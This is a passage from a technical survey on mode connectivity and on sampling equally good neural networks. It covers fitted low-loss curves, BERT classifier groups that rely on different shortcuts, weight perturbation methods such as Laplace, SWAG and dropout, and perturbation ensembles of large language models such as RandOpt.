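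All of these models classify images or predict text. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) applied the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and to NanoCLIP, a small model that matches images with captions. The researchers had to change the order in which layers move and use Adam for the retraining steps. Using one pair of endpoints for each model, they found paths where the training loss stayed below about 0.04 for the diffusion model and 0.09 for NanoCLIP, compared with highs of 0.17 and 6.69 for AutoNEB. Finding the paths took 59 and 77 hours, respectively, on one high-end graphics card.

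The diffusion path does much worse on held-out data than on training data. Its test loss rose to 0.15, not far below AutoNEB's 0.18, before returning to about 0.04 at the end. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along the path and used a standard quality measure to compare them with real images. The networks between the endpoints generally scored worse than the endpoints, even though their training loss was about the same. Sampling from this path by training loss alone would therefore give models of unequal quality.

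## Whether models along a path differ in what they compute

A low-loss path may contain many different models, or a single model with its weights rearranged. Garipov and colleagues tested their curves by averaging networks' predictions. Averaging two equally accurate networks usually lowers the error if they make different mistakes, because one network's confident correct answer can outweigh the other's wrong one, but it changes nothing if the networks always agree.

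In one experiment, two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100, each with a test error of 24.4%, were joined by a chain with one bend. When the starting network's predictions were averaged with those of a network at position $t$ on the chain, the error began to fall at about $t = 0.1$. From $t = 0.4$, before the bend, it was as low as the error from averaging the two endpoints. Averaging with a network less than halfway along the chain therefore helped as much as averaging with an independently trained one.

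Adding more networks from the chain to an ensemble of its two endpoints lowered the error only about as much as adding one independently trained network. The error was 22.0% for the two endpoints, 21.03% for 50 evenly spaced networks from the chain, and 21.01% for three independently trained networks. Overconfidence partly explains the small gain, since the networks between the bend and the ends tended to give probabilities too close to 1. Correcting for this lowered the 50-network ensemble's error to 20.7%.

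Ensemble error shows that networks make different mistakes, but not how their predictions change along a path. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predicted labels directly, using a small convolutional network with 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They built a path by taking points on the straight line between two trained networks and lowering the training loss from each point until they reached a nearby low-loss solution. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the resulting "tunnel", but the predicted labels came to differ from those of both endpoints. Because 29% of the images were misclassified, networks could disagree on many labels and still have similar accuracy.

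These experiments make it very unlikely that moving along a fitted curve only rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. They do not show whether the networks follow different rules, since two networks that both recognize animals by shape can still disagree about a blurry photograph.

### Text classifiers with different shortcuts

Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are linearly connected, as one would expect given that shared early training often prevents a barrier. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network often are not. They studied copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, 100 for each of two tasks and 48 for a third. The random seed determined the order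 of the training examples and, in the two larger groups, the starting weights of the final layer.

In the first task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will accept both conclusions. HANS, a diagnostic set by McCoy and colleagues, contains sentence pairs designed to expose such shortcuts, and its lexical overlap part tests for this one. In the second task, QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged. In the third, CoLA, the model decides whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the diagnostic set contains sentences from linguistics papers that were not used as sources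 for the training data.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by a stricter version of the loss barrier called the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \sup_{\beta, \gamma \in [0,1]} B\big(\gamma\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\theta_2,\; \beta\theta_1 + (1-\beta)\theta_2\big)$$

Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on a line are 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The barrier between the endpoints is 0, because the loss never exceeds 0.5. The convexity gap is 0.2, because the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 between the second point and the fourth.

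On each task, the models split into two groups, with small gaps within a group and large gaps between groups. The table lists the larger group's average scores, then the smaller group's.

| Task and measure | Ordinary validation data | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% / 83.9% | 30.1% / 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 / 0.872 | 0.436 / 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 / 0.600 | 0.537 / 0.576 |

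The MNLI result is the clearest. The groups differ by half a point on ordinary data and by 20 points on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Both groups score below the 50% expected from random guessing on that part because they usually mistake shared words for entailment, and the 12 models in the smaller group almost always do. But the smaller group tends to do better on another part of HANS, where the conclusion is a grammatical unit of the first sentence, as when "the train is late" follows "unless the train is late, we will meet". Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger group uses sentence structure and has learned a shortcut based on it, while the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

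The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. The QQP groups differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic set, and ordinary validation scores predict the gaps better than the diagnostic scores do. Juneja and colleagues concede that word order may not be the right description of what separates these groups. On CoLA, the smaller group is a single model. The grouping also depends on how the models are trained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups on MNLI, although its barriers were about as large as BERT's. The groups also largely disappeared when the team trained BERT's final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

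Longer fine-tuning would probably not have merged the groups. On QQP, models near the boundary between them sometimes drifted toward the larger group, but models well inside either group moved further into it as training continued.

Juneja and colleagues also fitted a curve between two MNLI models from different groups. Along the curve, the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant, while the loss on the lexical overlap examples rose to a peak. Along the straight line between the models, the MNLI loss peaked but the lexical overlap loss did not. Selecting models from the curve by their MNLI loss would therefore include some that do badly on the lexical overlap examples.

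### Cues planted in images

Diagnostic sets can expose a shortcut, but they don't show what else two groups of models do differently. Lubana and colleagues avoid this problem by building the shortcut into the data, which lets them test directly whether two networks are mechanistically similar, meaning invariant to the same interventions.

One dataset consisted of CIFAR-10 images with a small box added at a position that depended on the label. In another, each CIFAR-10 image was joined to a picture of clothing, and the label determined the class of clothing. Such cues are easier to learn than the content of the photograph, so networks trained with them tend to rely on them. Accuracy could then be measured with the cue removed, with the cue randomized, or with the cue kept and the photograph replaced.

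Networks trained with and without the cue had different mechanisms by this test. Both did well on images with the cue, but no straight line of low loss connected them, even after the team matched the order of their units. Quadratic curves could connect them. A curve fitted on images with the cue kept accuracy high on such images, but networks at different points on it responded differently when the cue was randomized. Lubana and colleagues also prove that a continuous low-loss path exists between networks with different mechanisms if the networks have slightly more units than they need to fit the data.

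They next took networks trained with the cue and fine-tuned them on images without it. After fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, a network usually remained linearly connected to the original and still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network became invariant to the cue. A barrier also appeared if the cue had predicted the label perfectly in the original training, because such a network had learned nothing else it could use on the new images.

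Connectivity-based fine-tuning is a way to produce a network with a different mechanism. It trains the network on a small set of images without the cue and adds two terms to the loss. The barrier term pushes up the loss near the middle of the line between the fine-tuned and original networks. The invariance term makes the average internal representation of each class similar with and without the cue. The table gives test accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, when 60% of the original training images had the cue.

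| Method | No cue | With cue | Random cue | Random image, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| Same, without the barrier term | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| Same, without the invariance term | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |

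After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks recognize about three quarters of the photographs when there is no cue, but when a cue is present they mostly follow it, even if it points to the wrong class. The full method removes most of this dependence. Either added term alone also removes much of it on this dataset, so these results only modestly support the importance of the barrier. The barrier term matters more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on images with a random cue is 36.4% with the term and 17.5% without it.

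A barrier can force a change of mechanism without determining the new mechanism. On the dataset with clothing pictures, a version without the invariance term reached 71.3% accuracy with no cue but only 20.1% with a correct cue. Apparently, it still relied on the cue but had learned to avoid the class the cue indicated rather than choose it.

### A conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must have different mechanisms if no symmetry of the architecture makes a straight low-loss line between them possible. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) treats as established that a missing linear connection indicates that the networks rely on different attributes. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still calls the claim a conjecture.

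The conjecture is equivalent to saying that networks with the same mechanism can always be linearly connected after suitable alignment. Someone who samples models from straight lines needs the converse, that linearly connected networks have the same mechanism, and neither claim implies the other.

Lubana and colleagues' proof for a simple case in fact supports the converse. It covers networks with one hidden layer that average the outputs of their ReLU units. On a straight line between two such networks, each unit's output for a given input is a convex function of $t$, flat while the unit is inactive and sloping while it is active. If both endpoints fit the data exactly and the loss stays at zero in between, the average of these functions must be constant. A sum of convex functions can be constant only if none of them has a kink, so no unit can switch on or off along the line. The two networks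 must therefore have the same units active for every training input.

Networks that rely on features of different complexity cannot meet this condition. A single threshold might separate the classes on one feature, while another feature requires several because the classes alternate along it. The two networks' units then switch at different places, and no reordering can make them match. This shows that a difference in mechanism causes a barrier when the features differ in complexity, but not that every barrier comes from a difference in mechanism.

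### Barriers between networks that work alike

Swapping two units in the network for $|x|$ produced a barrier of 1/3 between two copies of the same function. Trained networks can also have a barrier between them while giving nearly the same answers. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers with different seeds to classify elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, by whether their rank is 0 or 1. The rank measures how plentiful a curve's rational solutions are. Each network was about 99% accurate. Along the straight line between two networks, accuracy at the worst point averaged 44%, and none of the 1,225 pairs was linearly connected. Yet the two networks in every pair agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves.

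Konda concludes that the networks compute effectively the same function. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks that are each right 99% of the time on a yes-or-no question must agree at least 98% of the time, whatever their mechanisms. The internal evidence is more persuasive. In all 50 networks, first-layer attention concentrated on inputs at prime-numbered positions, which determine the values at all other positions. A linear formula could also recover the same number-theoretic quantity, which is closely related to the rank, from every network's internal state. These observations fit a shared mechanism, although Konda traced the circuit in only one representative network.

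Konda did not align the units before measuring the barriers, and notes that large barriers are expected without alignment. Alignment makes a barrier more informative, but it may be incomplete. Copies of ResNet-18 still had large barriers on CIFAR-100 after alignment, but this is not enough to conclude that each copy had learned a different rule.

Lubana and colleagues consider only permutations in their experiments. They argue that other symmetries are unlikely to matter because training rarely reaches the extra solutions those symmetries create. That argument does not apply well to transformers. In Theus and colleagues' small vision transformers, a substantial barrier remained after permutation but disappeared once they also allowed a rotation.

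This objection applies less to the text classifiers, because they all start from the same pretrained weights and their units should already be in matching order. Juneja and colleagues checked this by applying the Git Re-Basin method within each attention head, and found that the best match left every unit where it was. They acknowledge that they may have missed some permutations.

Even so, distance in weight space sorts the MNLI models about as well as the convexity gap does, so the barriers may simply reflect how far apart the groups are.

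### Different models on one straight line

A line without a barrier does not guarantee a shared mechanism either. Lubana and colleagues point out that one can interpolate between any two exact solutions of a linear problem. If two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal the correct output $y$ throughout the training data, then the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$ both have zero loss, and so does every mixture $(1-t)x_1 + tx_2$. Randomizing $x_1$ raises the loss of $f$ but not of $g$, and randomizing $x_2$ does the reverse. Mixtures with $0 < t < 1$ have higher loss in both cases, so the line contains three mechanisms with no barrier between them.

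The features in this example are equally complex, a case the proof does not cover. Lubana and colleagues think this case matters little in practice, because a network trained on data with several equally simple cues tends to learn them all. That may hold for clean synthetic cues, but correlated columns in a credit dataset are a harder case, since they are often about equally simple and may carry slightly different information.

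Models along a line without a barrier can at least differ in their predictions. Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023), in *Mode Combinability*, trained pairs of very wide ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and put their units in matching order. They then drew a separate mixing value for every weight, instead of using one value of $t$ for the whole network. The worst sampled network was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the average of the endpoints. When they took each weight whole from one network or the other at random, the worst loss of accuracy was 4.2 points. They report significant functional differences between the resulting models. The method gives a large region to sample from, but only for networks wide enough to align well, and their main experiments used 32 times the usual width.

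The text classifiers also vary within a group. On the lines between the MNLI models that did worst on lexical-overlap examples, the loss on those examples fell well below its value at either endpoint, although accuracy did not consistently improve. Models in the larger group that lie closer to the boundary behave slightly more like the smaller group. The lack of a barrier between two models is therefore stronger evidence that they share a broad strategy than that they treat every input alike.

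### What the endpoints determine

Sampling along straight lines between models tends to produce more models that use a strategy that an endpoint already uses. For MNLI, two models drawn at random from the 100 would come from different groups about 21% of the time, and five would include at least one from the smaller, bag-of-words group about 48% of the time. If all five came from the larger group, a thousand mixtures of them would probably include no bag-of-words model.

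A curve can cross from one strategy to another, but fitting it requires already having a model that uses each strategy. It is unclear whether a curve also passes through strategies that neither endpoint uses. The peak in lexical overlap loss that Juneja and colleagues found might be a sign that it does. The peak might also come from models that follow the same shortcut with more confidence, since Garipov and colleagues found overconfidence between the bends of their paths.

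The models on a curve also do not occur in the proportions that retraining would produce. Half of a curve between the two MNLI groups might lie near the smaller one, which only 12 of the 100 seeds reached. If no seed leads to a given mechanism, a curve between retrained networks may not include a model that uses it. Lubana and colleagues had to change the training data to obtain networks that ignored the cue.

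Straight lines may be more useful for comparing existing models. Juneja and colleagues found that gaps in the training loss alone predicted how well the MNLI models would do on lexical overlap, so a developer could look for separate groups without knowing the shortcut or having a diagnostic set for it. Measuring all pairs of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, compared with about 500 to fine-tune the 100 QQP models. For networks trained from scratch, the developer would have to align the units first, and any remaining barrier could still result from poor alignment.

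## Random perturbation of trained weights

Fitting a curve takes two trained networks and a further training run. Adding random noise to the weights takes one trained network and no further training. The basic procedure is:

1. Choose a noise scale $\sigma$ and a tolerance for the loss.
2. For every weight in the network, or every weight in one layer, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add it to the weight.
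3. Evaluate the perturbed network on held-out data, after recomputing its batch normalization values if it has any.
4. Keep the network if its loss is within the tolerance, and discard it otherwise.
5. Return to the original weights and repeat with new random numbers.

Candidates are independent, so many computers can test them in parallel. Like the networks on a fitted curve, candidates that pass the check belong to the Rashomon set but not strictly to the underspecification set. The main decision is the value of $\sigma$, because too little noise produces near copies of the original and too much produces no samples that pass.

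### How much noise the loss allows

Close to the trained weights $\theta^*$, a second-order expansion approximates the loss. If $\varepsilon$ is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$L(\theta^* + \sigma\varepsilon) \approx L(\theta^*) + \sigma\, g^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac12 \sigma^2\, \varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The gradient is zero at a minimum, and even elsewhere its term averages to zero because the noise does. In the last term, the products $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ of two different entries also average to zero, while each $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages to 1. Only the diagonal of $H$ remains, and its sum is the trace:

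$$\mathbb{E}[\text{increase in loss}] \approx \tfrac12 \sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H) = \tfrac12\sigma^2 \sum_j \lambda_j$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is an eigenvalue of the Hessian and equals the curvature of the loss along one of a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Moving a distance $d$ along direction $j$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda_j d^2$. A direction with a very small eigenvalue is called flat.

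Suppose a network has a million weights. The curvature is 10 in 100 directions and 0.0001 in all the others, and the loss may rise by at most 0.01. The trace is about 1,000 + 100 = 1,100, so $\sigma$ can be at most $\sqrt{0.02/1100}$, or about 0.0043. The 100 steep directions account for 91% of the expected increase and so largely determine the limit. A move along a single flat direction could be as long as $\sqrt{0.02/0.0001}$, or about 14, over 3,000 times the typical size of the noise in that direction.

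The noise still moves the network a total distance of about 4.3, but this is made up of small steps in a million perpendicular directions, and a prediction may depend strongly on only a few of them. Suppose an applicant's score changes by 0.01 for each unit moved along one flat direction and depends on no other. Random noise would typically change her score by 0.00004, while moving as far as the tolerance allows along that direction would change it by 0.14, which could reverse the decision. A large random sample could therefore make her score look settled when an equally good model would give her a different answer.

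The figure of 14 assumes that the quadratic approximation still holds at that distance. In a real network the loss may begin to rise much sooner, so the weights could have less room to move in a flat direction.

In high dimensions the loss increase also varies little from one draw to the next. In the example its standard deviation is 0.0013, so about half the draws stay within the tolerance at $\sigma = 0.0043$ and nearly all do at 0.0037. If the noise affects only one layer, the relevant trace is the sum of that layer's entries on the Hessian's diagonal, so a layer with little curvature can take more noise. This is one reason to set the noise separately for each layer, as Ley and colleagues do.

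### Noise shaped by the curvature

Since the steep directions use up most of the allowance, an obvious improvement is to leave them out. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, estimate the $m$ steepest directions and confine the noise to the rest. Their method needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, which a computer can calculate without storing the whole matrix. They also show that one can skip the sampling. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each remaining direction, the standard deviation of the prediction for input $x$ is approximately $\sigma$ times

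$$\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \big\| (I - UU^\top)\, g_x \big\|$$

where the columns of $U$ are the $m$ steep directions and $g_x$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. The score $\mathcal{E}_m(x)$ is the length of the part of that gradient that lies in flat directions. If $m$ is too small, some steep directions remain and the score is too high. If $m$ is too large, the method discards flat directions along which the prediction can vary.

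To test the score, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks with different seeds on each of four small tabular datasets. The correlations between the score for each test input, averaged over the 20 networks, and the standard deviation of the networks' predictions were 0.50, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.87. The flat directions around a trained network can therefore help identify the inputs on which retrained networks will disagree. They do not show how large the disagreement will be, because the score leaves $\sigma$ undetermined. A score from a single network would probably be less reliable than the average used in this test.

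The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, keeps every direction but adds less noise where the curvature is high. It treats the loss, summed over the training examples, as the negative logarithm of a probability distribution over the weights. Replacing the loss with its quadratic approximation turns this distribution into a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$. The noise in direction $j$ then has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, and the variance of a prediction is approximately

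$$\mathrm{Var}(x) \approx \sum_j \frac{(\xi_j^\top g_x)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\xi_j$ is the unit vector in direction $j$.

Shaping the noise increases its standard deviation in each flat direction only about threefold over uniform noise. If the Laplace noise in the example is scaled to the same tolerance, every direction contributes equally to the expected increase in loss, and the standard deviation in each flat direction is 0.014. Leaving out the steep directions gives the same figure. This is still a thousand times smaller than 14 because nearly a million flat directions share the tolerance. Moving much further in one direction requires choosing that direction deliberately, as steered perturbation does.

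The Laplace approximation is also inaccurate in the flattest directions. As the curvature $\lambda_j$ approaches zero, the noise scale $1/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ grows without limit, and the noise moves the weights far outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Madras and colleagues point out that these directions are a clear sign that the data leave the prediction undetermined. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every eigenvalue, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are small. That constant then determines how far the samples spread in the flattest directions.

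The unscaled method also does not account for any tolerance. With $p$ weights, $n$ training examples and no added constant, the quadratic approximation implies an average rise in loss per example of $p/2n$. This rise is 10 for a million weights and 50,000 examples, which is far too large for any Rashomon set. Laplace samples therefore need the same loss check as any others.

SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates the shape of the noise from training itself. After ordinary training, one continues with a fairly high learning rate and records the weights at regular intervals, for example once per epoch. One then fits a Gaussian to these snapshots and draws new networks from it:

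$$\theta = \bar\theta + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\, s \odot z_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, D z_2$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the average of the snapshots, $s$ holds the standard deviation of each weight, and the $K$ columns of $D$ are the last $K$ snapshots' deviations from the average. The entries of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The first random term changes each weight independently. The second moves many weights together, in combinations that occurred during training, but it spans at most $K$ dimensions out of millions.

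SWAG avoids computing the Hessian but needs some extra training epochs. Its snapshots all come from the end of one training run, so they usually lie in the same basin, a region where straight lines between solutions cross no loss barrier.

### Dropout after training

Another drawback of adding the same amount of noise to every weight is that it can disturb two networks differently even if they compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but the same noise is then ten times as large relative to the outgoing weights. Multiplying each weight by a random factor avoids this because the noise is proportional to the weight.

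Dropout perturbs a network at random by switching off some of its units. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani left it on after training and used the spread of the resulting predictions to measure uncertainty. Each random choice of units gives a different network, but their method does not check whether that network is still accurate.

Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, perturb weights with dropout and discard the networks whose loss exceeds a tolerance. Bernoulli dropout sets each unit's weights to 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Gaussian dropout multiplies them by a normally distributed number with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. On a dataset of credit card applications, with $p$ = 0.04, discarding the networks above the tolerance cut the variance of the predicted scores from 0.0021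 to 0.0001 (both at the 80th percentile of applicants), so most of the apparent uncertainty had come from networks that no longer performed well enough.

They also calculate how likely a dropout network is to pass. The simplest case is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of $\kappa$ times the sum of the squared weights. If the features are scaled so that $X^\top X = I$, moving from the best weights $w^*$ to $w$ raises the penalized loss by $(1+\kappa)\|w - w^*\|^2$. Bernoulli dropout changes this squared distance by $p\|w^*\|^2$ on average. A quantity that is never negative exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most its mean divided by $\varepsilon$, so

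$$\Pr(\text{increase} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \frac{(1+\kappa)\,p\,M}{\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on $\|w^*\|^2$. With $M = 1$, no penalty, a tolerance of 0.1 and a dropout rate of 1%, at least 90% of dropout models pass. For Gaussian dropout, $\alpha$ replaces $p$.

For neural networks with Gaussian dropout, the result is that with probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$L(W_D) - L(W^*) \le \frac{M^K\, \overline{\|x\|^2}}{\rho}\Big[(m\alpha+1)^K - 1\Big]$$

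where $W^*$ and $W_D$ are the weights before and after dropout, $K$ is the number of weight matrices, $m$ is the width of the widest layer, $M$ limits the sum of squared weights in each matrix, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of an input. The result requires activation functions that do not amplify differences, such as ReLU. It covers squared error and the Brier score (squared error on predicted probabilities), but not cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

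The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. The main experiments of Hsu and colleagues use networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, so $K = 2$ and $m = 1{,}000$. Even if $M$ and the average squared input length are both 1, $\alpha$ must be about 0.0000005 to guarantee an increase of at most 0.01 with 90% probability. In the experiments, values of $\alpha$ up to 0.6 changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. The result that nearly all dropout networks pass as the network gets wider also depends on shrinking $\alpha$ faster than $1/m$.

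The proof also assumes that the loss cannot rise by more than the squared change in the outputs. This is true if the original network fits the data exactly, but may not be otherwise. For example, if an output moves from 1 above its target to 2 above it, the squared error rises by 3, while the squared change is 1. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a dropout network is in the Rashomon set, and its loss has to be checked.

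The method is fast. Hsu and colleagues tested it on six small tabular datasets, three financial and three medical, and on two image datasets. The table shows the average seconds per model for four of the eight.

| Dataset and network | Retraining | Gaussian dropout | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, one hidden layer | 0.11 | 0.0038 | 29 |
| Adult Income, one hidden layer | 19.35 | 0.063 | 306 |
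| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 485 | 4.1 | 118 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 3,985 | 1.3 | 3,019 |

These times exclude training the original network. The speedup of up to about 5,000 times reported in the abstract is relative to adversarial weight perturbation, a steered method that is slower than retraining on the datasets where both were timed.

A sample contains only part of the Rashomon set, so it can only underestimate how much the models in the full set disagree. A method that finds more disagreement within the same tolerance is therefore better. On the tabular datasets, dropout mostly found more disagreement than retraining. On two of them, retraining found almost no people whose decision would change under another model in the sample, while dropout found many.

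On some datasets, however, the comparison gave dropout an advantage. The original networks trained for 100 epochs, but the retrained ones trained for only 1 to 60, depending on the dataset, to produce models with a range of losses. With a tolerance of 0.004, 81% of the retrained networks passed the check on Adult Income. On the credit card data, less than 3% passed (about 16 of 600), compared with 72% of the Gaussian dropout networks. A sample of 16 is less likely to include a conflicting decision than a larger sample.

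On the image datasets, by contrast, retraining found more disagreement than dropout. Hsu and colleagues explain this by the fact that dropout searches only the neighborhood of one solution. Spreading 100 dropout samples over five retrained networks instead of one raised the estimates. On the tabular Adult Income dataset, dropout also found visibly different amounts of disagreement around five networks trained from different initial weights, so an estimate based on one network partly depends on which network is used.

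Dropout can still reveal a great deal when retraining is too slow. Hsu and colleagues used it to study how YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, locates people in photographs. Among detectors with nearly the same average precision, the predicted boxes conflicted for 30% to 50% of the samples. Retraining might have revealed more conflicts, but this lower bound is enough to show that the choice of model matters.

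### Thickets around large pretrained models

In all these examples the original network is already good at its task, and noise can hardly improve it. Large language models are different, because they train on a broad mixture of text and may be far from the best weights for any one task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to such models and found that many of the perturbed copies did better than the original. They measure this with the solution density,

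$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[ s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m \big]$$

where $s$ is the score on a task and $m$ is the required improvement. With $m = 0$, it is the share of perturbed models that at least match the original.

In a test of 500 perturbations with $\sigma = 0.005$ on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share that matched or beat the original model rose with size from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The density also rose with size for positive values of $m$, so the trend is not only that larger models suffer less damage. The same $\sigma$ also moves the largest model eight times as far as the smallest, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights.

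A second measure, spectral discordance, concerns whether the same perturbations help on different tasks. It ranks the perturbed models on each of $M$ tasks, calculates the correlation $C_{jk}$ between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and subtracts the average correlation from 1:

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \ne k} C_{jk}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is 0 if the same models come first on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Gan and Isola conclude that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, each good at some tasks and worse at others.

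A high discordance is not enough to support that conclusion. $\mathcal{D}$ would also be close to 1 if each perturbation changed a few answers on every benchmark roughly at random, because the rankings would then be unrelated. When noise damages a small model as a whole, all the scores fall together, which makes $\mathcal{D}$ low. Part of the rise in $\mathcal{D}$ with model size may therefore come from larger models' greater tolerance to noise.

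A true specialist should also beat the original model on new problems from the same task. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this with 18 language models. For each model, they drew 300 perturbations, kept the 20 that did best on one set of GSM8K problems, and tested those on another set. On average, a fifth of the 20 still beat the original, and for six of the models none did, which suggests that many apparent specialists had done well on the first set by chance.

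A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests when perturbations produce varied behavior. They trained a simple network to continue curves, then perturbed its weights and tested it on a straight line. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the perturbed networks continued the line in many different ways, some better than the original's. After training on lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect and the perturbed networks hardly differed from it. A credit model trained for a single purpose seems closer to the second case, so perturbing it may not produce the diversity found around a large language model.

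### Turning the perturbations into a better model

RandOpt, the algorithm that Gan and Isola built on these findings, has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ random perturbations, usually 5,000, with $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.003.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 training examples and keep the best $K$, usually 50.
3. For each new question, let the $K$ models vote and return the most common answer.

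RandOpt uses no gradients, yet it often matched standard methods such as reinforcement learning with the same training compute. On Countdown, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 60.6% to 73.7%. The test questions were separate from the 200 used to select models, so lucky selection does not explain these gains. But RandOpt answers each question with 50 models, while most of the baselines use one.

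Some of the improvement is superficial. On 19.0% of the GSM8K test problems, the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the automatic checker rejected. On another 12.3%, the original model answered incorrectly and RandOpt answered correctly.

Gan and Isola name PEP, a 2020 method, as the closest precedent for their own. PEP also averages the predictions of randomly perturbed networks, but it tunes only the size of the noise and does not select among the networks.

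### The same gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains and then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. They found that most of the gain did not require perturbing all the weights. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct solved 66.6% of Countdown problems on its own and 90.8% with noise on every weight. Noise on a single component of its first layer block recovered at least 85% of that gain.

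Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and perturbed the model's outputs. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. They drew one random number per token, added it to that token's logit, and always chose the token with the highest total. Each set of random numbers defines one ensemble member, which uses the same numbers at every step and for every question. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

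On MATH-500 this raised the model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. (The starting accuracy differs from the one Gan and Isola report because the model could write longer answers.) Weight noise reached 74.7% with the same 1,000 draws and 80.7% with 5,000. The table compares the methods on all seven tasks. The last column shows plain sampling, which draws 50 answers from the original model with ordinary randomness and takes a vote, without any selection.

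| Task | Original model | Weight noise, 5,000 draws | Logit noise, 1,000 draws | Plain sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
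| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

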